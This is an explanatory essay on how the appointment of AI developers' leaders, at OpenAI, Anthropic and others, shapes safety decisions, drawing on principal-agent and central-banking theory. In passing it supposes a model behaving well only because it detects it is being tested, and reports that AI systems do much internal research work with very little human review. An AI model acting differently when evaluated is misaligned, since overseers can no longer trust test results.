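# Who chooses the leaders of AI developers, and how the choice affects safety decisions

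## Who appoints the leaders of AI developers, and what those leaders decide

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. At each company, a handful of leaders decide when to train a new model, how long to test it, and whether to release it. A nonprofit foundation appoints these leaders at OpenAI, and a trust does so together with the founders at Anthropic. At other companies, investors or a government may appoint them. Whoever appoints the leaders can usually remove them too. Because the models can do serious harm as well as good, those who appoint the leaders may indirectly influence how much risk everyone else faces.

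Leaders decide, for example, when to release a new model. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that tests show is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and better safeguards would take another two months. Releasing it now brings in revenue and keeps customers from leaving for a rival, while waiting lowers the chance that somebody uses the model for an attack. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) call this point "a decisive moment" because many risks come from accidents with a particular system or from its misuse, and before release the company can still find faults and hold the system back.

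For now, senior managers make the go/no-go decisions at AI developers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found from public sources that people still make these decisions, including chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "responsible scaling officers", who oversee a developer's own safety policy.

OpenAI's managers answer to the board of directors of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every member of that board and can replace directors at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes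 those words from the commitments that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, secured when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. As a nonprofit, the Foundation has no shareholders, so its sitting directors choose new directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of them, so he has a say in who oversees him.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to a board of seven. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders elect the other three, and Amodei and his six co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. Amodei therefore helps choose three of the seven directors who could dismiss him. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls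 powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Principals, agents and safety decisions

An *appointer* is whoever can choose, and usually dismiss, the leader of an AI developer or the directors who choose that leader. The *leader* is the person with day-to-day authority over the developer, normally the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation and the board of OpenAI Group are both appointers, because the Foundation chooses the board's directors and the board chooses the chief executive.

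A *safety decision* is a choice that trades speed or revenue against the risk of harm, such as delaying a release, pausing a training run or paying for safeguards. Setting the price of a subscription affects revenue but is not a safety decision. Some safety decisions get much less outside attention than others. Pistillo and colleagues include among these the decisions to use a model inside the company and to loosen the oversight of AI systems already working there.

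In economists' terms, whoever appoints a leader is a *principal*, who entrusts decisions to somebody else, and the leader is the *agent* who makes them. The agent often knows more than the principal and often wants something slightly different. When both are true, the principal can't simply trust the agent's decisions and can't easily check them. Boards of directors tend to face both problems. Many directors work part-time and depend on what managers tell them, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so a board that wonders whether a model is safe to release has to ask the people who are proposing to release it.

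Leaders are also principals, the economists' term for people who delegate work to agents. Increasingly they delegate to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which the AI industry also calls agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. They also put the share of internal AI activity that human staff review at less than 0.01%. A chief executive who approves a release based on tests that AI systems ran and summarised may know little more about the model than the board does.

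### Shareholders, boards and votes

A share in a company normally gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and a vote. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board of directors and on a few large matters such as mergers, but not on whether to release a model.

The board sets the company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives, but it does not run the company day to day. Most safety decisions reach the board only if a manager brings them to it or a rule requires it.

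OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose, even if doing so lowers the near-term value of their shares. The legal form allows directors to be cautious but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how cautious to be, which is one reason it matters who the directors are.

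Some companies also issue shares with extra votes. Under the usual rule of one vote per share, whoever owns most of the company controls it. Founders who want to raise money without losing control can keep a special kind of share, often with ten votes each. Anthropic goes further, with a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while all the shares on sale to the public carry 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The Class F share is held by a separate company, which the seven founders run with one vote each. Any four founders can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote, even against an investor who owned every public share. The Trust's "Class T" share elects a majority of the directors but carries no claim on the company's profits.

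The table sets out who holds these powers, as of late November 2026.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the leader | Who has the last word on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | The Group board, whose members the Foundation can replace at any time | Senior management, unless the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halts the release |
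| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | The board; the Trust can replace four of its members but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive | Senior management, under the board |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Not checked; SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive | Not checked | Not checked |
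| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Where an entry is marked "Not checked", the company may well have published the answer. The last column is least certain for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Pistillo and colleagues describe senior staff across the industry and do not say which officer signs off at each company. The line on Musk comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which contrasts his position with the seven-way split among Anthropic's founders.

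Sources disagree about even some of the firmer cells. Jennings said that the Foundation alone has the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the right to hire directors as exclusive but the right to fire them as "non-exclusive", which would mean that somebody else can remove a director too. Overlap between the two boards also complicates the Foundation's power. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the Delaware terms, which required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. If the rest sat on both boards, a Foundation that wanted to replace the company's board would be asking most of its own directors to remove themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's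 founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### Selection, dismissal and incentives

The people who appoint an AI developer's leaders can affect safety decisions through whom they choose, the threat of dismissal, and the instructions and pay they set.

*Selection* can affect safety decisions long after an appointment, because a cautious leader will be cautious about releasing a model even if the appointer doesn't know the release is coming. In 2026, OpenAI's boards gained two very different kinds of member. In July, David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took their appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In September, the Foundation announced that Paul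 Christiano would join its board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021, and takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

The effect of an appointment depends on the powers of the post as well as the views of the person who fills it, so a tally of two appointments for commerce and one for safety is incomplete. The two bankers are voting members of the board that can replace the chief executive. Christiano observes that board without a vote, but he sits on the Foundation committee that can halt a release.

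A board's power to dismiss a chief executive can affect decisions even if the board never uses it. A chief executive who expects the board to object to a hasty release has a reason to delay it before anyone asks. This deterrent works only if the board has the power to dismiss, is likely to find out what the leader did, and seems willing to act. The threat is weaker when the power is indirect. Anthropic's Trust, for example, would first have to install directors who agreed with it, and those directors would then have to vote Amodei out.

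The threat of dismissal can also push leaders toward either more or less caution. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its share structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That shields the company's leaders both from investors who want faster releases and from any investors who think they are going too fast. Whether such protection makes a company safer depends on what its leaders would do with the freedom and on who could otherwise dismiss them.

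*Incentives* cover what the appointer tells the leader to aim for and what the leader gains or loses by the result. The Delaware terms give OpenAI Group's directors an unusually blunt instruction: on safety and security issues, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Pay may well push the other way, since a leader who holds shares gets richer when the company grows. Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, some possibly as options, according to prospectus figures reprinted by Financial Express. At the offer price of $83 a share, they would be worth roughly $20 billion. He and the other founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reports, which weakens the personal motive but still leaves them with an interest in a high share price. No salary or bonus that a board could plausibly set would matter much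 next to a holding of that size, so at a company still run by its founder, the appointer can probably do little to influence the leader through pay.

Those who appoint leaders have their own incentives. When OpenAI's reorganisation closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also had a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's trustees own no stake in Anthropic. If money influences appointers, the Foundation and the trustees would probably want somewhat different things from the leaders they appoint.

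The channels are worth distinguishing because their effects differ. If an appointer influences decisions mainly by choosing the leader, its influence should outlast its power. A leader chosen by cautious trustees, for example, would stay cautious after the trustees had gone. Influence that rests on the threat of dismissal should fade once the leader feels secure. Pay and instructions should change the behaviour of a leader already in the job.

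### Would the decisions change?

All of this leads to one question. If the appointer changed and everything else stayed the same, would the safety decisions change?

"Everything else" means the technology, the rivals, the law and the company's need for money. These factors are hard to isolate because in practice they occur together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. If Anthropic holds back a model, the reason may be the Trust, or it may be that cautious people founded the company and also liked the idea of a trust. A simple comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI cannot separate the two explanations.

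Who formally appoints a developer's leaders matters less than it seems, according to many commentators. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is about how one appointer has used its powers, and different directors might use them more.

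The argument from competition is more fundamental, because it would apply whoever appointed the chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. Zvi, however, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier of AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If he is right, a chief executive chosen by cautious trustees and one chosen by impatient investors might release much the same model within weeks of each other.

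How far the argument applies depends on how long a developer can delay before customers, staff and investors start to leave. A developer might keep them through two more months of testing but lose them during a year's pause in training. In that case, whoever appoints its leaders could make a real difference to whether it does the extra testing, but almost none to whether it pauses training.

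## Why the choice of person matters when contracts and rules fall short

To get whatever caution competition allows, a board can tie the chief executive's pay to safety, write rules or check the executive's work. These methods are imperfect, for reasons economists have spent about fifty years explaining, so safety decisions depend partly on who holds the job.

### The costs of keeping an agent in line

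Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked what it costs a principal when the agent wants something different. Economists now distinguish two things that make such an agent hard to control. *Hidden action* means the principal can't see what the agent does. For example, a board doesn't attend the meetings where a chief executive presses the testing team to look harder for faults, or to finish by Friday. *Hidden information* means the agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as an engineer's private suspicion that a new model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

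Both make delegation expensive. The principal spends money on *monitoring*, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budgets, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent may spend something on *bonding*, or guaranteeing its own good conduct, as a chief executive does by inviting outside evaluators to examine a model before release. The *residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent decides differently than the principal would. More monitoring reduces that loss, but every check takes time and money, so at some point a sensible board stops adding checks. If the agent already wants what the board wants, the residual loss is smaller at any level of monitoring.

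Their main example is a founder who sells shares. A founder who owns the whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a grander office is a dollar poorer. After selling 5% of the shares, the same founder is only 95 cents poorer, and so spends a little more freely. Investors who see this coming pay less for the shares, so the founder ends up bearing the cost of the extravagance. Safety decisions lack that correction because they can harm people who never invested in the company. If a criminal uses a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed without having received any discount in advance. Even a founder who owned every share would bear only the part of the harm that came back to the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

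Jensen and Meckling noted in a footnote that the right to hire and fire the manager has a value of its own, but left the matter to a future paper. They modeled how the incentives of a single manager change, but whoever appoints the manager can also replace that person.

### Why paying for results can make things worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that bonuses can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores may drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. When an AI developer's board sets its leader's bonus, it can read revenue off the accounts every quarter, but it can't do the same for the chance of a serious accident, because in most years no accident happens whether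 the leader was careful or careless.

Suppose a chief executive is happy to work 50 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how those hours are split. The board asks for 30 hours on revenue and 20 on safety, and gets them. Then it adds a bonus that grows with revenue. An hour on revenue now earns the leader extra money, an hour on safety doesn't, and the two are equally tiring, so all 20 safety hours move to revenue. The leader may even start working 55 hours, all on revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the employer gets nothing of value when it is completely neglected, the best contract is a flat wage, even for an employee who doesn't mind financial risk.

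Few real leaders would drop safety altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the milder case, in which the two kinds of work compete for attention but the agent does some of each. The best rate of bonus for the measured task, α, is then:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much an extra hour on one task adds to the strain of an hour on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes tiring on its own. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, so the more the principal values safety, the smaller the revenue bonus α should be. If safety matters enough, α is negative and the board should cut the leader's pay when revenue rises, which a company seems unlikely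 to do.

A principal can also restrict the tempting activity instead of rewarding the neglected one, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, an AI developer could pay its sales staff on commission and give a flat salary to whoever approves releases. But the chief executive oversees both and still has to settle the conflict between revenue and safety.

That leaves the leader's own preferences. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal and an agent who share the same objective need no incentive pay. The flat wage works as well as it does only because the agent is willing to divide the hours as the principal asks. Real chief executives have their own views. On a flat salary, a leader who loves growth will find reasons to spend time on it, while one who worries about accidents will spend more time on testing. By choosing the right person, a board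 can therefore get behavior it could not write into a contract.

Founders' shares may matter more to them than any bonus, but a share price depends on more than this year's revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who owns an asset may be too cautious with it if nothing rewards using it. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would lose heavily from an accident that ruined the company, while a hired executive on a revenue bonus has less reason to worry about one.

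### Choosing an ally

Economists and political scientists use the term *ally principle* for the advice that a principal who delegates a decision should, other things equal, choose the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. A small example shows how much a board gains when the agent's preferences are closer to its own, and when the board would do better to make the decision itself.

A developer has finished a model and must decide how widely to release it, on a scale from 0, a handful of vetted testers, to 1, the widest release the board would ever want. The right answer for the board depends on how dangerous the model is, and before the test results are seen, every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. Only the chief executive sees the results and so knows the right answer. The chief executive also wants a wider release than the board does, by an amount b, so when the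 right answer is 0.5, a chief executive with b = 0.2 wants 0.7. The board's loss is the square of the gap between the decision and the right answer, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

A board that decides alone does best by picking the middle, 0.5. Its error can be anywhere from zero to half the scale, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates the decision, the chief executive always overshoots by exactly b, so the loss is b². With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from deciding alone. Delegating is better as long as b² is below 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29. The ally principle follows, because halving b cuts the loss from delegating to a quarter.

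The board could also ask the leader for advice and make the decision itself. In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein compared this approach with delegation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, concludes from Dessein's work that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Dessein also concluded that when they are that close, delegating is usually better than asking for advice, because a leader who wants a wider release than the board does has a reason to exaggerate how safe the model is.

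Suppose b = 0.1, so the leader wants a figure 0.1 above the right answer. A board that knows this will not believe an exact figure, but it can believe a vague one. The leader can say "low" when the right answer is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the board then picks 0.15 or 0.65. If the right answer is exactly 0.3, the leader wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so gains nothing by lying. The board's expected loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the leader decide. Once b reaches 0.25, the leader can't say anything that the board should believe. A board with the formal right to decide may therefore do better by letting the leader decide, unless it can check what the leader tells it.

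### A ceiling on what the leader may decide

A board can let the leader decide up to a limit, instead of delegating everything or nothing. Bengt Holmstrom studied such limited delegation in 1984, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the analysis in 1991. In their models, the principal pays no bonuses and controls the agent only by ruling out some decisions.

In the release example, the best limit is a cap at 1 − b, so with b = 0.2 the leader may choose anything up to 0.8. The leader always wants 0.2 more than the right answer, so the cap changes the decision only when the right answer is above 0.6. In those cases the right answer averages 0.8, which is where the cap puts the decision. The cap replaces a constant overshoot of 0.2 with an error that ranges from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low and is smaller in between. Over all cases, the expected loss falls from b² to b² − 4b³/3, or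 from 0.040 to 0.029.

| Leader's bias, b | Board decides alone | Board decides on the leader's advice | Leader decides freely | Leader decides up to a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The cap does little when the leader's goals are close to the board's. It becomes more valuable as their goals diverge, and it makes delegation worthwhile for any b below 0.5, rather than only below 0.29. A board that can't replace a leader it only partly trusts can therefore still use what the leader knows.

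For an AI developer, the cap is a release threshold reserved to the board. The chief executive decides alone on anything below the threshold and can't go above it. Park describes real organisations that use similar rules, which set out what nobody may do and who must review exceptions, because prudence and safety margins are hard to measure and write into contracts. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has a similar power to halt a release, but it judges each case, while the cap in the example is fixed in advance. Case-by-case review improves on a fixed cap only if the reviewers learn more than they can infer from the leader's request. If they know only that the leader wants to go past 0.8, their best guess is still 0.8.

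Measuring the board's loss by squared error makes too much caution and too little equally bad. Most people would think it worse to release a dangerous model a month too early than to delay a release for a month unnecessarily. If going too far is four times as bad for the board as falling equally short, the best cap for b = 0.2 drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A cap also works only on decisions that the board can see, and the directors may not know how widely staff are using a model inside the company.

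The ally principle assumes other things are equal, but the candidate who agrees with the board may know less. A candidate with b = 0 who understands the tests only well enough to tell whether the right answer is in the upper or lower half of the scale has an expected loss of 1/48, or about 0.021. An expert with b = 0.2 does worse, at 0.040, and an expert with b = 0.1 does better, at 0.010. So a board should accept quite a lot of ignorance to avoid a leader with very different priorities, but not to avoid a slight disagreement.

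The ally principle is also only about what is good for the appointer. An investor who wants speed will pick a leader who wants speed, and the public may be worse off. Sometimes an appointer can gain by choosing somebody with different preferences, as a government may when it picks a central banker who dislikes inflation more than ministers do. Nobody can observe b directly. Because the job pays so well, candidates have good reason to sound like the board's allies, so the board has to judge them by their past actions.

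### Do individual leaders change what companies do?

Judging leaders by their past behaviour makes sense only if they bring lasting habits to a job and those habits affect the company's decisions. As with Anthropic and its Trust, a leader's influence is hard to separate from the company's. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, partly addressed this problem by following slightly more than 500 top managers who each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. Their data covered about 600 companies from 1969 to 1999. If research spending is unusually high at two companies under the same manager, the manager is a more likely explanation than either company's traditions.

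Bertrand and Schoar first predicted each company's decisions from its own long-run average, the year, and circumstances such as cash flow. Then they added a separate term for every manager and measured how much more of the variation they could explain. The share explained rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 78% to 83% for research and development spending, but only from 39% to 41% for debt. Profits also differed by manager. A manager at the 75th percentile raised the return on assets by about three percentage points, and one at the 25th lowered it by about as much.

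They also checked whether managers kept their habits when they changed companies. For each percentage point that research spending at a manager's first company was above the predicted level, spending at the second was about 0.65 of a point above its own predicted level. When they repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the figure dropped to 0.09, so most of the change came after the manager arrived. Research spending is probably the closest thing in their data to a safety decision, because it costs money now and its benefits are hard to measure. They did not claim to have shown cause and effect, since boards don't assign managers to companies at random.

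Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate the study and generally found weaker effects. When they shuffled the data so that managers appeared at companies where they had never worked, the results were about as strong as with the real careers. Adding a few hundred terms to a statistical model can evidently improve its fit even when the managers they represent had nothing to do with the decisions. The rise from 25% to 36% for acquisitions may therefore be due more to the method than to the managers.

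*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examines how company policies changed after chief executives left American companies between 1990 and 2007. Some left for reasons unrelated to how the company was run, while others left when the board wanted a change or the company was in difficulty. After the unrelated departures, policies varied no more than usual, though they would be expected to vary more if every new leader imposed a personal style. After the other departures, policies changed by unusually large amounts, and by more where the board probably had a deeper pool of candidates. The paper also found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, which directly contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

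The choice of AI leaders can still matter despite this result. A board that loses its chief executive by bad luck and is content with the company's direction will probably look for someone similar, and little will change. If the board wants a new direction, it looks for a different kind of person, and the company's policies change as a result. On that reading, the leader matters largely as a way for the appointer to get what it wants. A sceptic could reply that companies in trouble change course whoever is in charge. The finding about the pool of candidates is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, since companies may also change course more often in industries with many candidates.

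Chief executives' deaths offer a cleaner test, because boards don't choose when they happen. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) identifies 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In an earlier version of the paper, Jenter reported that many of the deaths caused large rises or falls in the share price, and that these changes predicted how well the company then performed. Investors evidently thought that the person at the top made a difference. They also thought that many boards had kept the wrong person, so an appointer with the power to choose an ally may still fail to find one. This need not conflict with the finding that policies stay steady after an unplanned departure, because one leader can carry out the same investment policy much better than another.

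Differences between individual managers may matter more in some industries than others. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos (2021) theorize that managers focus their limited attention on what they already understand. In their theory, this widens small initial differences in expertise in a complex business until two companies behave very differently, but narrows them in a simpler one. AI development is very complex. A chief executive who came up through safety research and one who came up through sales might both begin by taking safety seriously, but they would ask for different briefings and notice different warning signs.

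The closest evidence on risk comes from *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, which links a company's systematic risk to its managers' personal histories. Systematic risk is the part of a share's price changes that comes from movements in the whole market. Companies run by managers who started their first job during a recession had a different exposure to that risk than other companies. This is a risk to shareholders, and a company can be a safe investment while selling a dangerous product. Still, the effects were stronger in smaller firms and in firms without an independent board, where managers have more influence. If safety decisions follow the same pattern, the leader's attitude to risk should matter most at developers whose directors are least able to overrule the leader.

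## Appointing someone more cautious than oneself: the theory of the conservative central banker

The best-known exception to the ally principle is the *conservative central banker*, who sets interest rates and dislikes inflation more than the government does. Economists developed the theory to explain why a government that wants low inflation might appoint one, but the reasoning could apply to anyone who has trouble keeping a promise and can appoint somebody else to keep it.

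### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977) used the example of houses on a flood plain to explain the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government would rather nobody built there, because dams and levees are expensive. If it announces that it will never pay for flood defences, and people believe it, nobody moves in. But people know that once houses are there, the government's best course will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the levees. The government acts sensibly at every step and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have spared it the expense.

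Patents work in a similar way. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government cancelled the patent, but then few people would bother to invent the next thing.

*Time inconsistency* means having reason to promise something now and reason to break the promise when the time comes. It arises because people act early on what they expect the policymaker to do later. By the time the policymaker has to decide, those people have already acted, so it no longer has any reason to consider how expectations of its decision influence them. If nobody acted on expectations of later policy, deciding afresh each time would be best. Time inconsistency doesn't require a weak will or a change of mind, and Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause either.

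In the main example, employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap and companies hire more people. A government therefore has reason to promise stable prices and then create a little surprise inflation. Once employers and workers learn to expect it, they build it into wages, so inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower.

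In 1983, Robert Barro and David Gordon developed this argument into a simple model that economists still use. They also showed that reputation can help, because a government that deals with the same people every year may resist causing a burst of inflation in order to keep their trust.

### Rogoff's appointee

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed changing the person who decides. In a simple version of his argument, society's loss in a given year is:

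loss = λ(y − k)² + π²

Here π is inflation, which society would like to be zero, and y is how far output is above its normal level. Society would like output to be above normal by k. The weight λ is how much society cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. ε is a shock that arrives afterwards, such as a jump in the price of oil, which would make it negative. Shocks average zero.

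The central bank sees the shock and then chooses π, when it is too late for πᵉ to change. It raises inflation until the benefit of slightly more output equals the cost of slightly more inflation, which happens when π = λ(k − y). Substituting for y gives:

π = λ(k + πᵉ − ε) / (1 + λ)

Employers and workers can do this calculation too. They don't know the shock in advance, so they expect πᵉ = λ(k + πᵉ)/(1 + λ), which is true only if πᵉ = λk. Putting that back into the bank's choice gives the inflation that actually occurs:

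π = λk − [λ/(1 + λ)]ε

The first term, λk, is average inflation. It does no good because everybody expects it, so output is still at its normal level on average. The second term is useful because it is the bank's response to shocks that nobody could have planned for.

Suppose λ = 1 and k = 2. Average inflation is 2, and the bank offsets half of each shock, so a shock that would have cut output by 1 cuts it by 0.5. If the government instead appoints a central banker with λ = 0.25, who cares a quarter as much about output, average inflation falls to 0.5. But this banker offsets only a fifth of each shock, so the same shock cuts output by 0.8.

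The table shows how society fares under different bankers, judged by society's own λ of 1. The size of a typical shock is the standard deviation of the shocks.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Society's loss, typical shock of 1 | Society's loss, typical shock of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banker who shares society's preferences (λ = 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| A conservative banker (λ = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
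| A banker who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| A government that can't break its promise | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

Rogoff proved that the best appointee is more conservative than society, but not infinitely so. If the banker starts out sharing society's preferences, making the banker slightly more conservative lowers average inflation and barely worsens the response to shocks, because a small departure from the best response does little harm. A banker who ignores output delivers zero inflation on average. Giving that banker a slight concern for output would barely raise average inflation but would noticeably soften the effect of every shock. The best λ is therefore in between, at about 0.14 when the typical shock is 1 and about 0.53 when it is 4.

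An unbreakable promise would be even better, as the last row shows. Rogoff's proposal is for a government that can't make such a promise but can choose who runs the central bank.

### From inflation to dangerous models

Rogoff wrote about monetary policy, so applying his reasoning to AI developers is an analogy that depends on whether his premises also hold for them.

Suppose a developer's board sincerely promises to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until good safeguards are ready. A year later the company has such a model, the safeguards need another three months, and a rival is about to launch. The board now has reason to decide that its existing safeguards are good enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that voluntary safety commitments tend to erode under this kind of pressure, because safety costs money that rivals can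 avoid spending, and because developers judge whether they have met their own standards. A board that foresees the temptation could appoint a chief executive who puts more weight on preventing harm than the board does.

This temptation becomes time inconsistency only if other people acted on the promise before the model was ready, as employers and workers act on a central bank's inflation promise when they agree wages. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may join an AI developer because they expect it to be careful. Legislators may put off writing a law if they expect voluntary policies to work. Rivals may test their own models for longer if they don't expect to lose customers by it. This matters if, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, no developer can risk slowing down alone.

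The board gets all of these benefits before release day. If everyone foresees that it will break its promise, the researchers go elsewhere, the legislators write their law and the rivals hurry. The board then releases the dangerous model having gained nothing from its promise, much as the government in Rogoff's model gets inflation of 2 and no extra output.

People seem to rely on such promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a commitment in Anthropic's earlier safety policy to pause development. After the company revised the policy in 2026, Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people's reactions to promises it then abandoned.

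The shocks in Rogoff's model correspond to what the board learns after making its promise. An AI model that did alarmingly well on a test may turn out to be harmless, or it may be unusually good at finding weaknesses in hospital software before criminals do. A rival may also have already released something equally capable, so that holding the model back protects nobody. A very cautious leader would respond too little to such news, and the public would go without safe and useful models. The board should therefore want a leader who worries more about harm than it does but can still be persuaded by good evidence. If Rogoff's result carries over, the leader's preferences should be closer to the board's when future models are harder to predict. This is a little surprising, since people often cite uncertainty about AI as a reason for more caution.

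The analogy is weaker on the economic cost of caution. In Rogoff's model, a conservative banker doesn't reduce average output, because inflation that everyone expects gains society nothing. A cautious leader of an AI developer will regularly cost the company money, because a new model brings in revenue whether or not anyone expected its release. The board gets something in return only if staff, regulators or rivals behave differently because of whom it appointed. Otherwise, Rogoff's argument is no reason to depart from the ally principle.

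Outsiders also have to believe that the leader is cautious. In the model, everybody knows the banker's λ, but outsiders would have to judge a chief executive by past decisions, as the board does.

Another argument for a cautious appointee doesn't depend on expectations. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, points out that looser monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months, while the inflation arrives after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore create too much inflation. AI releases may involve a similar delay, because revenue starts almost at once and criminals may need months to learn how to misuse a model. A patient leader would therefore be better, but an impatient board has little reason to appoint one. Somebody who takes a longer view, such as a legislator or a founder drafting the company's charter, would have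 to arrange the appointment in advance.

### Penalties and targets

If a central banker is too willing to create inflation, the government could penalize the banker for it. Walsh (1995) showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* that in the basic model a suitable penalty works better than a conservative appointee. Suppose the banker shares society's λ of 1 and loses an extra 4 units for every point of inflation. The penalty cancels the constant temptation to raise output above normal. Average inflation falls to zero and the banker still offsets half of every shock, just as if the government had made a promise it could not break. In general, the right penalty is 2λk per point.

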